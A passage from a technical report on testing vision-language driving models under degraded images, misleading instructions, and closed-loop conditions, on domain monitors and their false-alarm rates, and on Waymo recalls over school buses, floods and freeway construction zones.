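Engineers hope that a VLA's explanations will reveal when its driving has become unreliable, and the Alpamayo R1 experiments give some support for this. When altering the input changed the explanation, the mean deviation was 21.8 m, compared with 4.1 m when the wording stayed the same. In one clip, the explanation from the clean run was about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead. After the alteration, it was about keeping the lane "since no critical agent needs attention".

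The amount of text that changed did not predict the size of the deviation. The correlation between word overlap and deviation was −0.027, and almost complete rewrites came with no larger deviations than moderate edits. The two papers also describe the changes differently. In *Lost in Fog*, 98.9 per cent of changed explanations involved a new action word or a different object, and a negligible share were pure paraphrases. In *When and How Severely*, 71 per cent kept the same category of action, and many were surface rewrites. Both findings can be true, since a model can name a different object and still brake, but it is unclear how often the stated reason changed in a way that mattered.

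Some of the changes in the explanations may have little to do with image quality. Alpamayo R1 generates text by random sampling. The researchers used the same random seed for the clean and altered runs, but a slight change to the image can still lead to a different word and then a different sentence. Light noise changed 18 per cent of explanations without a significant effect on error. Repeating the clean runs with another seed would show how many explanations change by chance.

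Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that the link is also a correlation. When they limited the model to a single token of text, the mean error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. Generating the explanation may therefore help planning, although cutting the text short could have disturbed the model in other ways. Neither result shows that the stated reason caused the path. Showing this would require the kind of scene editing described earlier for safety cases.

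The path can change even when the explanation does not. About 35 per cent of deviations above 5 m occurred without a change in wording, and the text sounded equally confident with clean and damaged images.

An older benchmark, DriveBench, shows that a model can sound informed without using the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 VLMs on 20,498 questions about road scenes, using clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image, and black images that left only the words of the question. On multiple-choice questions about what objects were doing, where guessing would score about 33 per cent, GPT-4o answered 59.0 per cent correctly with clean images and 59.5 per cent with black ones.

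The questions gave clues to the answers by stating which camera had captured the object and where it appeared in the picture. Models could also guess "going straight", since most traffic does. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers because "going straight" was correct for 78.6 per cent of the original questions about the car's own movement, but some models still defaulted to common answers. Others clearly used the images, such as Phi-3, whose accuracy fell from 54.5 to 17.5 per cent without them.

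These scores are out of date because the models are from 2024 or earlier. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition with a track on damaged driving images, lists 75.5 per cent on perception questions for its baseline, the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The black image is still a useful control, because a model that ignores the camera will appear unaffected by fog, and only a run with black images would show how much of the baseline's score came from the pictures.

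### Collisions when damage hides a road user

In real driving, damage often affects only part of an image, for example when there is mud on the lens or the sun is low. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, tested whether the position of the damage matters. They selected 691 recorded scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist on the car's path, and placed a dark patch or glare either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. They then used the recorded movements of the people and vehicles to check whether the planned path would cause a collision.

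AutoVLA, a research vision-language-action model (VLA), had a collision rate of 16.1 per cent with clean images, 16.9 per cent with a patch placed away from the road user, and 20.9 per cent with the patch over the road user. In 36 of the 39 scenes where only the patched run led to a collision, AutoVLA planned to travel further than it did with the clean image. Qwen-Drive, another VLA, slowed down when a patch hid the road user, and its collision rate barely changed. Because the two models responded to the same patch in opposite ways, a limit measured on one VLA cannot be assumed to hold for another.

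The effect of fog was less consistent. In the first set of scenes, fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 percentage points, from 2.4 per cent, the largest effect in that set. In a second set of 599 scenes, which Guo and Song had reserved for a final comparison, the rate was 5.2 per cent with and without fog. An engineer who used only the first set would have chosen a much stricter limit on driving in fog.

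The comparison between positions is more informative than either collision rate, because the rates do not predict crashes. AutoVLA hit something in 16 per cent of clean scenes, mostly because it kept going towards stationary cars that the human driver had stopped behind. The median time to first contact was 4.5 seconds, and only 0.6 per cent of clean plans collided within 3 seconds. A real car would make many new plans in that time.

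Earlier images also mattered. When glare affected only the latest of AutoVLA's four frames, the collision rate was 16.6 per cent, close to normal. Guo and Song used this finding to build a repair that fills the damaged area, or replaces the whole frame, with the last clean image. It reduced AutoVLA's rate of collisions with a hidden road user from 21.0 to 16.0 per cent. In their tests, the clean image was 2 seconds old. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time, and the image will not show that a child has since stepped off the kerb.

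Other sensors can make up for a poor image if the model uses them. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) degraded camera and lidar data in 250 scenes. In fog, the error of their camera-only model rose from 0.43 m to 0.62 m, while that of a version with lidar and radar rose only from 0.39 m to 0.41 m. In darkness, the error of the version with lidar and radar still rose to 0.57 m, although darkness does not affect lidar and the researchers had left the lidar data clean.

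Models with a language component did no worse than others on damaged images. Motion blur raised the collision rate of UniAD, an end-to-end network without a language component, from 0.13 to 1.18 per cent. It raised the collision rate of DriveVLM, a vision-language model that the researchers rebuilt from its published description, from 0.29 to 0.38 per cent.

### Corrupted and misleading instructions

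Researchers can also damage a VLM's text input. Liao and colleagues deleted words from the prompt to simulate a partly lost message. The camera-only model's error rose from 0.43 m to 1.92 m and its collision rate from 0.18 to 1.10 per cent, far more than in fog. A manufacturer can prevent most of this with a fixed prompt and an ordinary checksum, which detects altered text before it reaches the model.

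Cabin conversation is harder to exclude from a car that listens to its passengers. Liao and colleagues added such conversation to the prompt of OpenEMMA, another VLM-based driving system, and the system produced no valid path in 2,919 of 5,689 frames. The remaining paths had an average error of 1.06 m, only slightly above the 0.95 m measured with clean prompts. The researchers add a penalty for invalid outputs because an average over valid paths alone would hide the failures in just over half the frames.

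Another benchmark, SCD-Bench, uses undamaged images to test how VLMs respond to unsafe requests and false statements. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025) wrote its 5,043 questions about 824 road images for *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Some questions contain a dangerous instruction, such as accelerating through a red light. Others falsely state that a police officer is directing traffic near some cones, or ask the car to follow "the bus" when there are two. A response is safe if the model rejects the instruction or false statement, or asks for clarification.

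GPT-4o responded safely in 83.2 per cent of cases overall, but in 42.5 per cent when the instruction referred to an ambiguous or missing object. InternVL2-8B, the best open model, responded safely in 53.5 per cent of cases overall, and Qwen2-VL-2B in 0.1 per cent. These models are from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades matched human experts' grades in 99.74 per cent of cases.

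The safety rate, like the "reject instruction" pattern in SimLingo's safety case, needs a counterpart that measures wrong refusals. Zhang and colleagues count "Change lanes to the right and accelerate" as a malicious instruction, although it is reasonable on an empty road. The police officer questions are also one-sided. They test whether a model accepts that an officer is present when there is none, but the taxi at the burst water main has to work out what a man at the scene means.

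*ICR-Drive* (2026) runs such tests in closed-loop simulation, where a misread instruction affects everything that follows. People can also deliberately mislead driving models with altered images or text, which is mainly a security problem.

### Tests in which the car actually drives

Most of the results so far come from open-loop tests. Closed-loop tests with damaged cameras are older than VLAs. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) reports 2,700 simulated runs, lasting about 80 hours in total, in which every image was altered before it reached a trained driving agent. Guo and Song describe a recent successor, Bench2Drive-Robust, which tests failed camera streams, errors in the car's measured motion and delayed control.

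Delay can severely impair closed-loop driving. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a test of delayed commands on Bench2Drive, a set of routes in the CARLA simulator. The car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings until each new command took effect. The driving score was 50.24 out of 100 with a delay of 500 milliseconds and 11.32 with a delay of one second. At one second, the car succeeded on fewer than 1 per cent of routes, but the model also made only one decision per second, so the result reflects both the delay and the infrequent decisions.

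An open-loop test cannot reveal whether a model responds too slowly. In the noise experiments, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. This delay did not affect its error scores because the recording did not advance while the model computed. Those times apply to a research set-up, but any version in a car would need its own limit on response time.

Unusual situations can also lower a model's score, even when the images are clean. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), the driving model AutoMoT scored 97.63 on held-out Bench2Drive routes and 79.46 on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare conditions. Novelty probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the same model scored only 87.16 on a newer version of Bench2Drive. Adding a run-time system raised the Fail2Drive score to 91.75. Still, the loss of up to 18 points is a reason to be cautious about using image quality to define where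 a model works.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can also conflict. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares two versions of the model ReCogDrive. The version trained further in open loop produced collision-free plans in 76.5 per cent of open-loop tests, compared with 53.4 per cent for the version trained in closed loop. This is probably because the simulator executed only the first point of each path, so closed-loop training improved that point but not the rest. Another model in the paper had no collisions in any open-loop test because it barely moved, so collision figures need to be reported with a measure of progress.

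### Writing a measured limit into an ODD

To check the robotaxi's visibility limit of 150 metres, its maker would need to test fog levels between the two in the Alpamayo R1 study, which had visibility of about 500 and 100 metres, because performance can collapse suddenly. In one scene from *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a driving model's score fell gradually from 94.42 to 86.37 as the researchers increased the blur radius from 0 to 5. At 6, the planned path left the drivable area. The researchers chose that scene to illustrate a difference between models, so it does not show how common such drops are.

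An ODD specifies illuminance in lux, not the noise level σ, so the engineers would have to measure how noisy the taxi's cameras become as the light fades. They would also need to test combinations of conditions, because the taxi's ODD allows light rain at night and the Alpamayo R1 study applied fog, noise and darkness one at a time. They should also check the synthetic fog against recordings of real fog.

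The engineers could use these results to set a defensible limit for each physical condition, based on the manoeuvre that fails first and the worst position for glare or dirt. They could express the limit as a rate of missed stops or collisions instead of metres of deviation. It would apply only to one version of the model with one set of cameras.

At the burst water main, such a limit would keep the taxi from consulting the VLM about the man or the board when the light is too poor. In good light, the taxi could consult the VLM even if the model could not work out which driver the man was beckoning. Testers cannot find out when the model misreads such scenes just by adding noise to the picture. They would have to vary the gestures and the wording on the board, let the other drivers react, and record where the taxi went.

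## Tests of monitors that detect the edge of the domain

An ODD binds a vehicle only if a domain monitor, a component that judges during the drive whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD, raises an alarm early enough for the vehicle to respond. For example, a visibility limit of 150 metres does not protect anyone if a taxi keeps driving in 80 metres of visibility because its software has not detected the fog. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) treats this as part of the safety case. A manufacturer that limits its safety argument to the ODD must also ensure that the system will not leave it.

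After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, restrict what it does (for example, by no longer changing lanes), ask a remote assistant for help, or stop. Slowing down does little harm if the alarm was false. Remote help takes time, and a taxi at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it usually has to slow down or wait as well. Stopping in a traffic lane is the most drastic choice, and it creates a hazard if the alarm was false.

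### Shrinking the domain during the drive

An early proposal came from Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*. The vehicle keeps a copy of its ODD in software and shrinks it when part of the system fails:

current ODD = {x ∈ ODD : the parts still working can handle x}

Suppose the taxi's radar fails on a clear afternoon. The taxi can no longer handle light rain, so the system removes rain from the current ODD, but the taxi can still finish its trip in dry weather. A simpler design would have stopped it at once. Colwell's thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a proof of concept of this approach, developed with the University of Waterloo's research vehicle.

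The idea suits failures the car can detect. If the VLM adviser crashes or answers too late, the taxi can remove road works from its current ODD and plan a route around them. But if the VLM answers on time and misreads a gesture, it produces no fault code, so nothing triggers the restriction.

### Learning where a black box fails

Engineers can instead use simulation to learn when a component performs badly, even if they know nothing about its training. Torfah, Junges and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021) for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that steers an aircraft on the ground. TaxiNet uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line.

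The researchers ran 500 simulations with different times of day, weather and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would mostly meet that requirement a few steps later, because an alarm at the moment of failure would come too late. They used these labels to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, to predict failures and hand control to a backup controller.

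The tree raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, because the aircraft's own shadow interfered with TaxiNet. Alarms were much rarer under thick cloud. An engineer writing an ODD by hand would be very unlikely to exclude sunny afternoons, so a learned monitor can find limits that an engineer would miss by relying on intuition.

The monitor can also miss conditions that cause failures. With it running, the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centre line. Skid marks were not among the monitor's inputs. When the researchers added them, the new monitor switched to the backup controller after ten time steps on the marks and back to TaxiNet afterwards. A person first had to notice that the attribute was missing, as with an ODD written by hand. The simulator supplied the information about skid marks, but a real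 aircraft would need a reliable source for it, such as a runway map.

These were example runs, and the backup was a mock controller imitating a human. A later student project, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), suggests that the method becomes harder to use in traffic. Cluitmans trained similar monitors for a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one. In simple scenarios, collisions became very rare and the alarm rate stayed stable. In more complex ones, the monitors overfitted to their training runs and raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. Cluitmans reports both alarms and collisions, which is important because a monitor that always raised an alarm would prevent every collision by never letting the car drive.

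### Adding causes to uncertainty

A network's own uncertainty is another possible warning sign. Monte Carlo dropout estimates it by running the same image through the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines this estimate with what engineers know about the causes of failure, using the object detector in an automated valet parking system as an example.

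One method starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind other objects, and traces its causes back to measurable conditions such as light, rain, fog and speed. These causes become the nodes of a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Experts first estimate the probabilities, such as the chance of a missed detection in heavy rain, and simulation data can refine these estimates. During the drive, the car feeds the current conditions into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the detector. The same detector output can therefore be given less weight in fog than in clear air.

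Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated a proof of concept in the CARLA simulator, where a script changed the weather and the Bayesian network updated its confidence score. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, so the demonstration shows that the calculation runs but not whether a car should rely on it.

They also used a decision tree to refine the ODD's limits from simulated drives, but its output shows why such limits should be reviewed before they are accepted. For a car travelling above 57 km/h in rain heavier than 1.84 cm an hour, one pair of rules puts visibility of up to about 2.6 km inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. The visibility limit is backwards, and 57 km/h is unusually fast for valet parking. The rules probably reflect chance patterns in the simulated drives.

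For the taxi's VLM, the causal part of the method misses unlisted conditions, as the ODD taxonomies do, because a condition without a node cannot lower the score. The uncertainty estimate could help with these conditions, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the VLM makes consistently, and neither can repeated answers over several frames.

### General models as sensors for the domain

A monitor that checks the whole ODD needs to recognise hundreds of conditions, and training a detector for each would be expensive. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether VLMs could recognise these conditions without task-specific training. Three of the four researchers have ties to Volkswagen.

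The researchers took part of the ISO 34503 taxonomy, added finer concepts from vehicle development, and collected ten photographs for each of the resulting 232 concepts. "Trigger conditions" here means features of the surroundings that could cause trouble for any system, such as a hard-to-read sign. They left out moving objects such as pedestrians and vehicles, which existing detectors handle well. The table gives recall, the share of photographs for which a model named the right concept.

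| Category | Concepts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 55 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 96 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 42 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All | 232 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Llama 4 Maverick was weaker on rare markings and localised road defects. Molmo did poorly on lane counts, damage and bad weather. Small differences in the table mean little, since the weather category contains only 120 photographs and Maverick leads Gemini there by about ten.

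The prompt mattered more than the choice between the two best models. When GPT-4o received all 232 concepts in one list, its recall was 0.40. Splitting the task into five prompts, one for each category, raised recall to 0.59. Adding definitions and step-by-step instructions raised it to 0.73, but this version used about 24,500 tokens of text per photograph and submitted each photograph five times. A prompt that first classified the type of road and then offered only the concepts that fitted it reached 0.22, because misclassifying the road removed correct concepts from the list.

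Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a monitor on board a car but useful for checking a route in advance, when a person can correct the errors. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the photographs were easier than much of real driving, because the researchers chose them to show each concept unambiguously, mostly in daylight. A monitor matters most at night, in rain or when the lens is dirty.

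A monitor must also avoid false detections, which recall does not measure. If the ODD requires lane markings, the dangerous mistake is to report markings on a bare road, whereas missing snow is the dangerous mistake if the ODD excludes it. To measure false detections, Ünal and colleagues used Mapillary Vistas, a street-image dataset with more common objects. On this dataset, 82 per cent of GPT-4o's detections were correct, compared with 71 per cent of Gemini's, although Gemini missed fewer objects. They preferred GPT-4o for its higher precision because a false alarm can trigger an unnecessary stop, which is itself dangerous in dense traffic.

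### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

Familiar objects can mislead a car when they appear in unusual combinations. For example, a lorry carrying traffic lights can confuse a car that reacts to each object separately. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested a monitor for such cases in *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models*. An object detector described the scene in words, and a language model judged whether anything in the description could mislead the driving software. The simulated driving cases included billboards showing stop signs and lorries carrying traffic lights. The language model's judgements largely matched human reasoning.

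This is closer to what the taxi needs than a weather sensor is, and language models have improved greatly since 2023. However, the monitor can judge only what the description contains. "A man in a reflective jacket, cones, a board and a van" describes ordinary road works. The difficulty at the burst water main is telling which driver the man is beckoning, and if the description leaves this out, the language model has nothing to flag.

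A model that works directly from the image avoids the lossy description. *DriveSOTIF* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned such models to identify the perception hazards covered by ISO 21448, such as low sun or a wet, reflective road. The dataset has 1,114 images and 5,570 questions. Some questions, such as whether rain has reduced visibility, have short answers, and others require the model to explain a risk or recommend an action. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the short answers by 11.8 per cent and scores on the longer ones by 12.0 per cent. The models took an average of 0.59 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres.

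DriveSOTIF also reports case studies in Canada and China in which the fine-tuned models identified risks that would challenge experienced drivers. But it tests answers to questions about pictures, most of which were chosen because they showed a perception problem. A domain monitor would be used on ordinary streets nearly all the time, and a set of difficult pictures cannot show how often it would raise an alarm there.

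### Why most alarms could be false

That missing figure can matter more than the detection rate. Suppose 1 minute in 1,000 is outside the domain, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
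| Inside the domain | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. In general, if b is the share of minutes outside the domain, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The result depends heavily on where and when the car drives. During a week of fog in which 1 minute in 10 is outside the domain, 91 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Likewise, GPT-4o's 82 per cent on Mapillary Vistas would not apply to a rare condition, because most objects in that dataset are common.

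A taxi that drives ten hours a day would have about six minutes with false alarms and, on average, about half a minute with a real one. If the taxis stopped at every alarm, a fleet of 200 would make about 1,200 needless stops a day, many of them in traffic lanes. If remote assistants handled the alarms instead, at two minutes each, the false ones alone would take about 40 hours of staff time a day. In practice, alarms come in clusters. A smear on a lens might set off false alarms for an hour and cause one long stop instead of 60 short ones.

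For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand. By the earlier calculation, engineers could show this with 2,995 independent minutes of ordinary driving without a false alarm, which is only about 50 hours. Yet Ünal and colleagues, DriveSOTIF, and Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance did not measure the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving.

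Engineers can also raise the monitor's alarm threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more domain exits. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues instead accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous situations, but they warned that people usually learn to disregard a monitor that raises too many. A driverless taxi has no driver to disregard the alarm, so passengers and the traffic behind bear the consequences of false alarms.

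A graded response reduces unnecessary stops. The taxi slows down at the first alarm, checks a second monitor, and stops only if that monitor also raises an alarm. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the monitors make different mistakes. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones. About 90 per cent of the confirmed alarms are then real, but the two monitors together miss about 10 per cent of the minutes outside the domain, compared with 5 per cent for the first alone. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it confirms about 500 of them, and only 15 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real.

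### When one general model checks another

A second VLM can check the first, and few other components can interpret the same scenes, but it may make the same errors. Suppose the taxi's VLM misreads 200 of 10,000 road-works scenes. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of those errors would leave 10 undetected, while one that had learned from similar data and caught only 40 per cent would leave 120. A test on scenes chosen without regard to the first model's errors could miss this difference, because the monitor might do well on average but fail on the scenes that the first model misreads.

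DriveSOTIF shows how easily such dependence arises. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus wrote its captions, questions and answers, and GPT-4.1 checked them. People then reviewed a sample of 595 items and found errors in 3 to 4 per cent, and another round of manual corrections followed. That error rate is respectable, but a model fine-tuned on these answers is trained to reproduce the judgments of the models that wrote them, and the test questions came from the same process. If those models all make the same mistake, a higher score would not reveal it.

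Asking a model to check its own work is an even weaker safeguard. When Ünal and colleagues had GPT-4o reconsider its first answers and verify that the image supported each label, recall fell from 0.40 to 0.36, so the check did not help the model find conditions it had missed. It may have removed some wrong labels as well as correct ones, but the researchers could not measure this with their photographs.

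An independent monitor would need at least different inputs and different training data from the model it monitors, and a joint test with that model. Torfah and colleagues suggest that their monitor for TaxiNet can use the weather and the time of day, but might do better without the camera images or TaxiNet's output, since it is supposed to check those. They also want a monitor to be more trustworthy than the system it monitors. An engineer can read a decision tree and question its rules, but nobody can inspect a VLM in that way.

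At the burst main, using different inputs can solve only part of the problem. Lidar can detect a person beside a row of cones, which is enough to apply the earlier rule of stopping for anyone there. But lidar cannot read marker pen, so any component that interprets the board has to use a camera image. Even the remote assistant sees the scene through the taxi's cameras, although the assistant did not learn from the same web data.

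The joint test is therefore the most important one for a manufacturer to run. Engineers would collect scenes that the taxi's VLM gets wrong, run the monitor on them, and count how many errors it catches. They would have to repeat the test whenever the VLM or the monitor changed, because an update that improved both models' average accuracy could still make their remaining errors more alike. Buying the two models from different suppliers may help, but it is weak evidence that their errors differ when both suppliers train on much of the same web data.

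### Checking the path instead of the scene

A monitor does not have to recognise every dangerous scene if another component can reject dangerous actions. Waymo describes a separate on-board validation layer that checks every trajectory its driving system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers it essential for Level 4, arguing that people cannot easily see how a single network that goes from pixels to steering reaches its decisions.

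Engineers can bound outputs more easily than inputs because a path consists of positions and speeds, however strange the scene that led to it. One simple check, given here as an illustration and not as Waymo's method, requires the car always to be able to stop before the nearest obstacle on its path:

v·t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking, a the deceleration and d the distance to the obstacle. At 30 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 7.5 metres to stop. If the VLM outputs "proceed" but lidar shows a worker on the path 5 metres ahead, the check rejects the path. It doesn't depend on knowing why the VLM was wrong, so it works equally well against mistakes that nobody has listed.

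The check depends on detecting the worker. If the worker is still behind the digger, a path into the closed section can pass every physical test. A rule against driving past cones would rule out that path at many sites, but it would also stop the taxi where a flagger is correctly directing traffic through the cones.

Traffic laws pose the same problem. When the police officer from the earlier example waves the taxi across the centre line, the correct path breaks a traffic rule. A layer that enforces the rule strictly will reject the path and leave the taxi stopped at the collision. A layer that allows the exception needs an interpretation of the officer's gesture to confirm that it was a signal to cross. If that interpretation comes from the VLM, the layer no longer checks the VLM's reading independently.

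Waymo's layer is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It may therefore handle such exceptions better than fixed rules could, but it also has a component domain that needs testing. Waymo's own description does not give figures for how often the layer rejects a path, how many rejected paths would have led to a collision, or how many dangerous paths it has let through. It also does not specify which sensors or training data the layer shares with the rest of the system, so outsiders cannot judge how independent the layer is.

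*Certified Control*, a research proposal, uses a simpler checker. It argues that a conventional run-time monitor cannot meet all the demands of an autonomous vehicle. Instead, the driving software has to submit evidence with its proposed action, and a small, separate program verifies that evidence before the car acts. Tests in simulation and on a small physical racing car covered detecting obstacles with lidar and following a lane with a camera. The evidence for a clear road can be lidar measurements that a short program is able to check, but nobody has yet specified what evidence would show that a man in a reflective jacket meant this taxi and not the van.

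## What vehicles in service have shown

Vehicles in service meet conditions that nobody chose to test, so regulators' files on them include failures that engineers did not think to stage. The files contain much less detail about each failure than an experiment would provide. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet can carry out a recall by updating the software or newly restricting where and when its cars drive.

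Four recent cases have enough public detail to compare with an ODD.

| Case | Condition | Inside the ODD? | What the vehicles did | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, from September 2025 | School bus with its stop signals on | Yes | Slowed or stopped, then passed the bus | Software |
| Waymo, April 2026 | Flooded lane on a 40 mph road | Apparently | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Domain first, software to follow |
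| Waymo, April and May 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Freeways yes, closed lanes unclear | Drove past signs and between cones | Domain first, then software |
| Tesla, from 2023 | Glare, fog or dust | Unclear | Kept driving with a late warning or none | Software |

### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these two aims came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes determined that it was obstructing the bus, and drove past to clear the way.

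The feature for priority vehicles had existed before that release without causing this behaviour. The streets, the weather and the written domain had not changed, so the software update turned a known safe scenario into a hazardous one.

Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked the defect to 12 citations, all within about seven weeks, and to no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A rate per stopped bus would be more informative, but the recall report does not include the number of buses the cars encountered.

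Violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, describes one in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car met a school bus in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

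The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a remote assistant a yes-or-no question, which the assistant answered incorrectly. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why. A manufacturer that relies on remote assistants when a VLM outputs "cannot tell" would need to measure the assistants' error rate as well as the model's.

The January incident had a different cause from the one in the recall, so Waymo's fix could have worked as intended and still left other ways for a car to pass a school bus. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, and NHTSA wants to determine their causes.

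The published counts cannot show how well the fix worked. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, but *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, already cited that number on 24 November 2025, a week after the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). At the autumn 2025 rate, there would have been more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of term since then. If schools and police have kept watching as closely, zero is a large improvement.

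Austin's school district had instead asked Waymo to change the domain by not driving at the times when children are usually picked up and dropped off, and Topka asked whether the company had done so. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Time of day is a standard ODD attribute, so the exclusion would have been easy to write. It would also have taken taxis off the road at busy hours, would not have covered buses on other trips, and would have needed a separate safety argument under UL 4600. But it did not depend on anyone finding the cause. The January incident happened on a Monday morning while children were boarding, so it would almost certainly have fallen within the excluded hours, whether the mistake came from the software or from the assistant.

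### Floods and construction zones

Waymo narrowed its domain in two cases in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and reports no injuries. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and continued.

The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so a better water detector would not have prevented this. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads from what it calls the "approved scope of operation". The weather and road that day had therefore presumably been inside the domain, even if nobody meant the car to drive into deep water. The restriction keeps cars away from likely floods without relying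 on how they respond to one, but it also keeps them off many roads that turn out to be passable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

This approach suits floods because ODD taxonomies already include standing water, forecasts give some warning of it, and maps can show where it is likely to collect.

Construction zones proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. It is unclear from the report whether the earlier measures were in use there.

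Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to the system wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A list of planned closures would help in either case, but only with closures on the list.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, a day after the events. NHTSA describes this as a change to the "scope of vehicle operations". Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that has entered one.

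Restricting the domain was much faster than repairing the software, and it was possible before anyone knew the root cause. It worked because a route planner can exclude freeways. Waymo could not have excluded scenes in which the system prioritizes hazards incorrectly, because no map shows where those are.

The events also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. All the cars ran the same system and may have met the same layout of cones, so the seven events are more like one failed test repeated than seven independent failures. Any calculation that treats them as independent, including the rule of three, will overstate the strength of the evidence from the fleet's miles.

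### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

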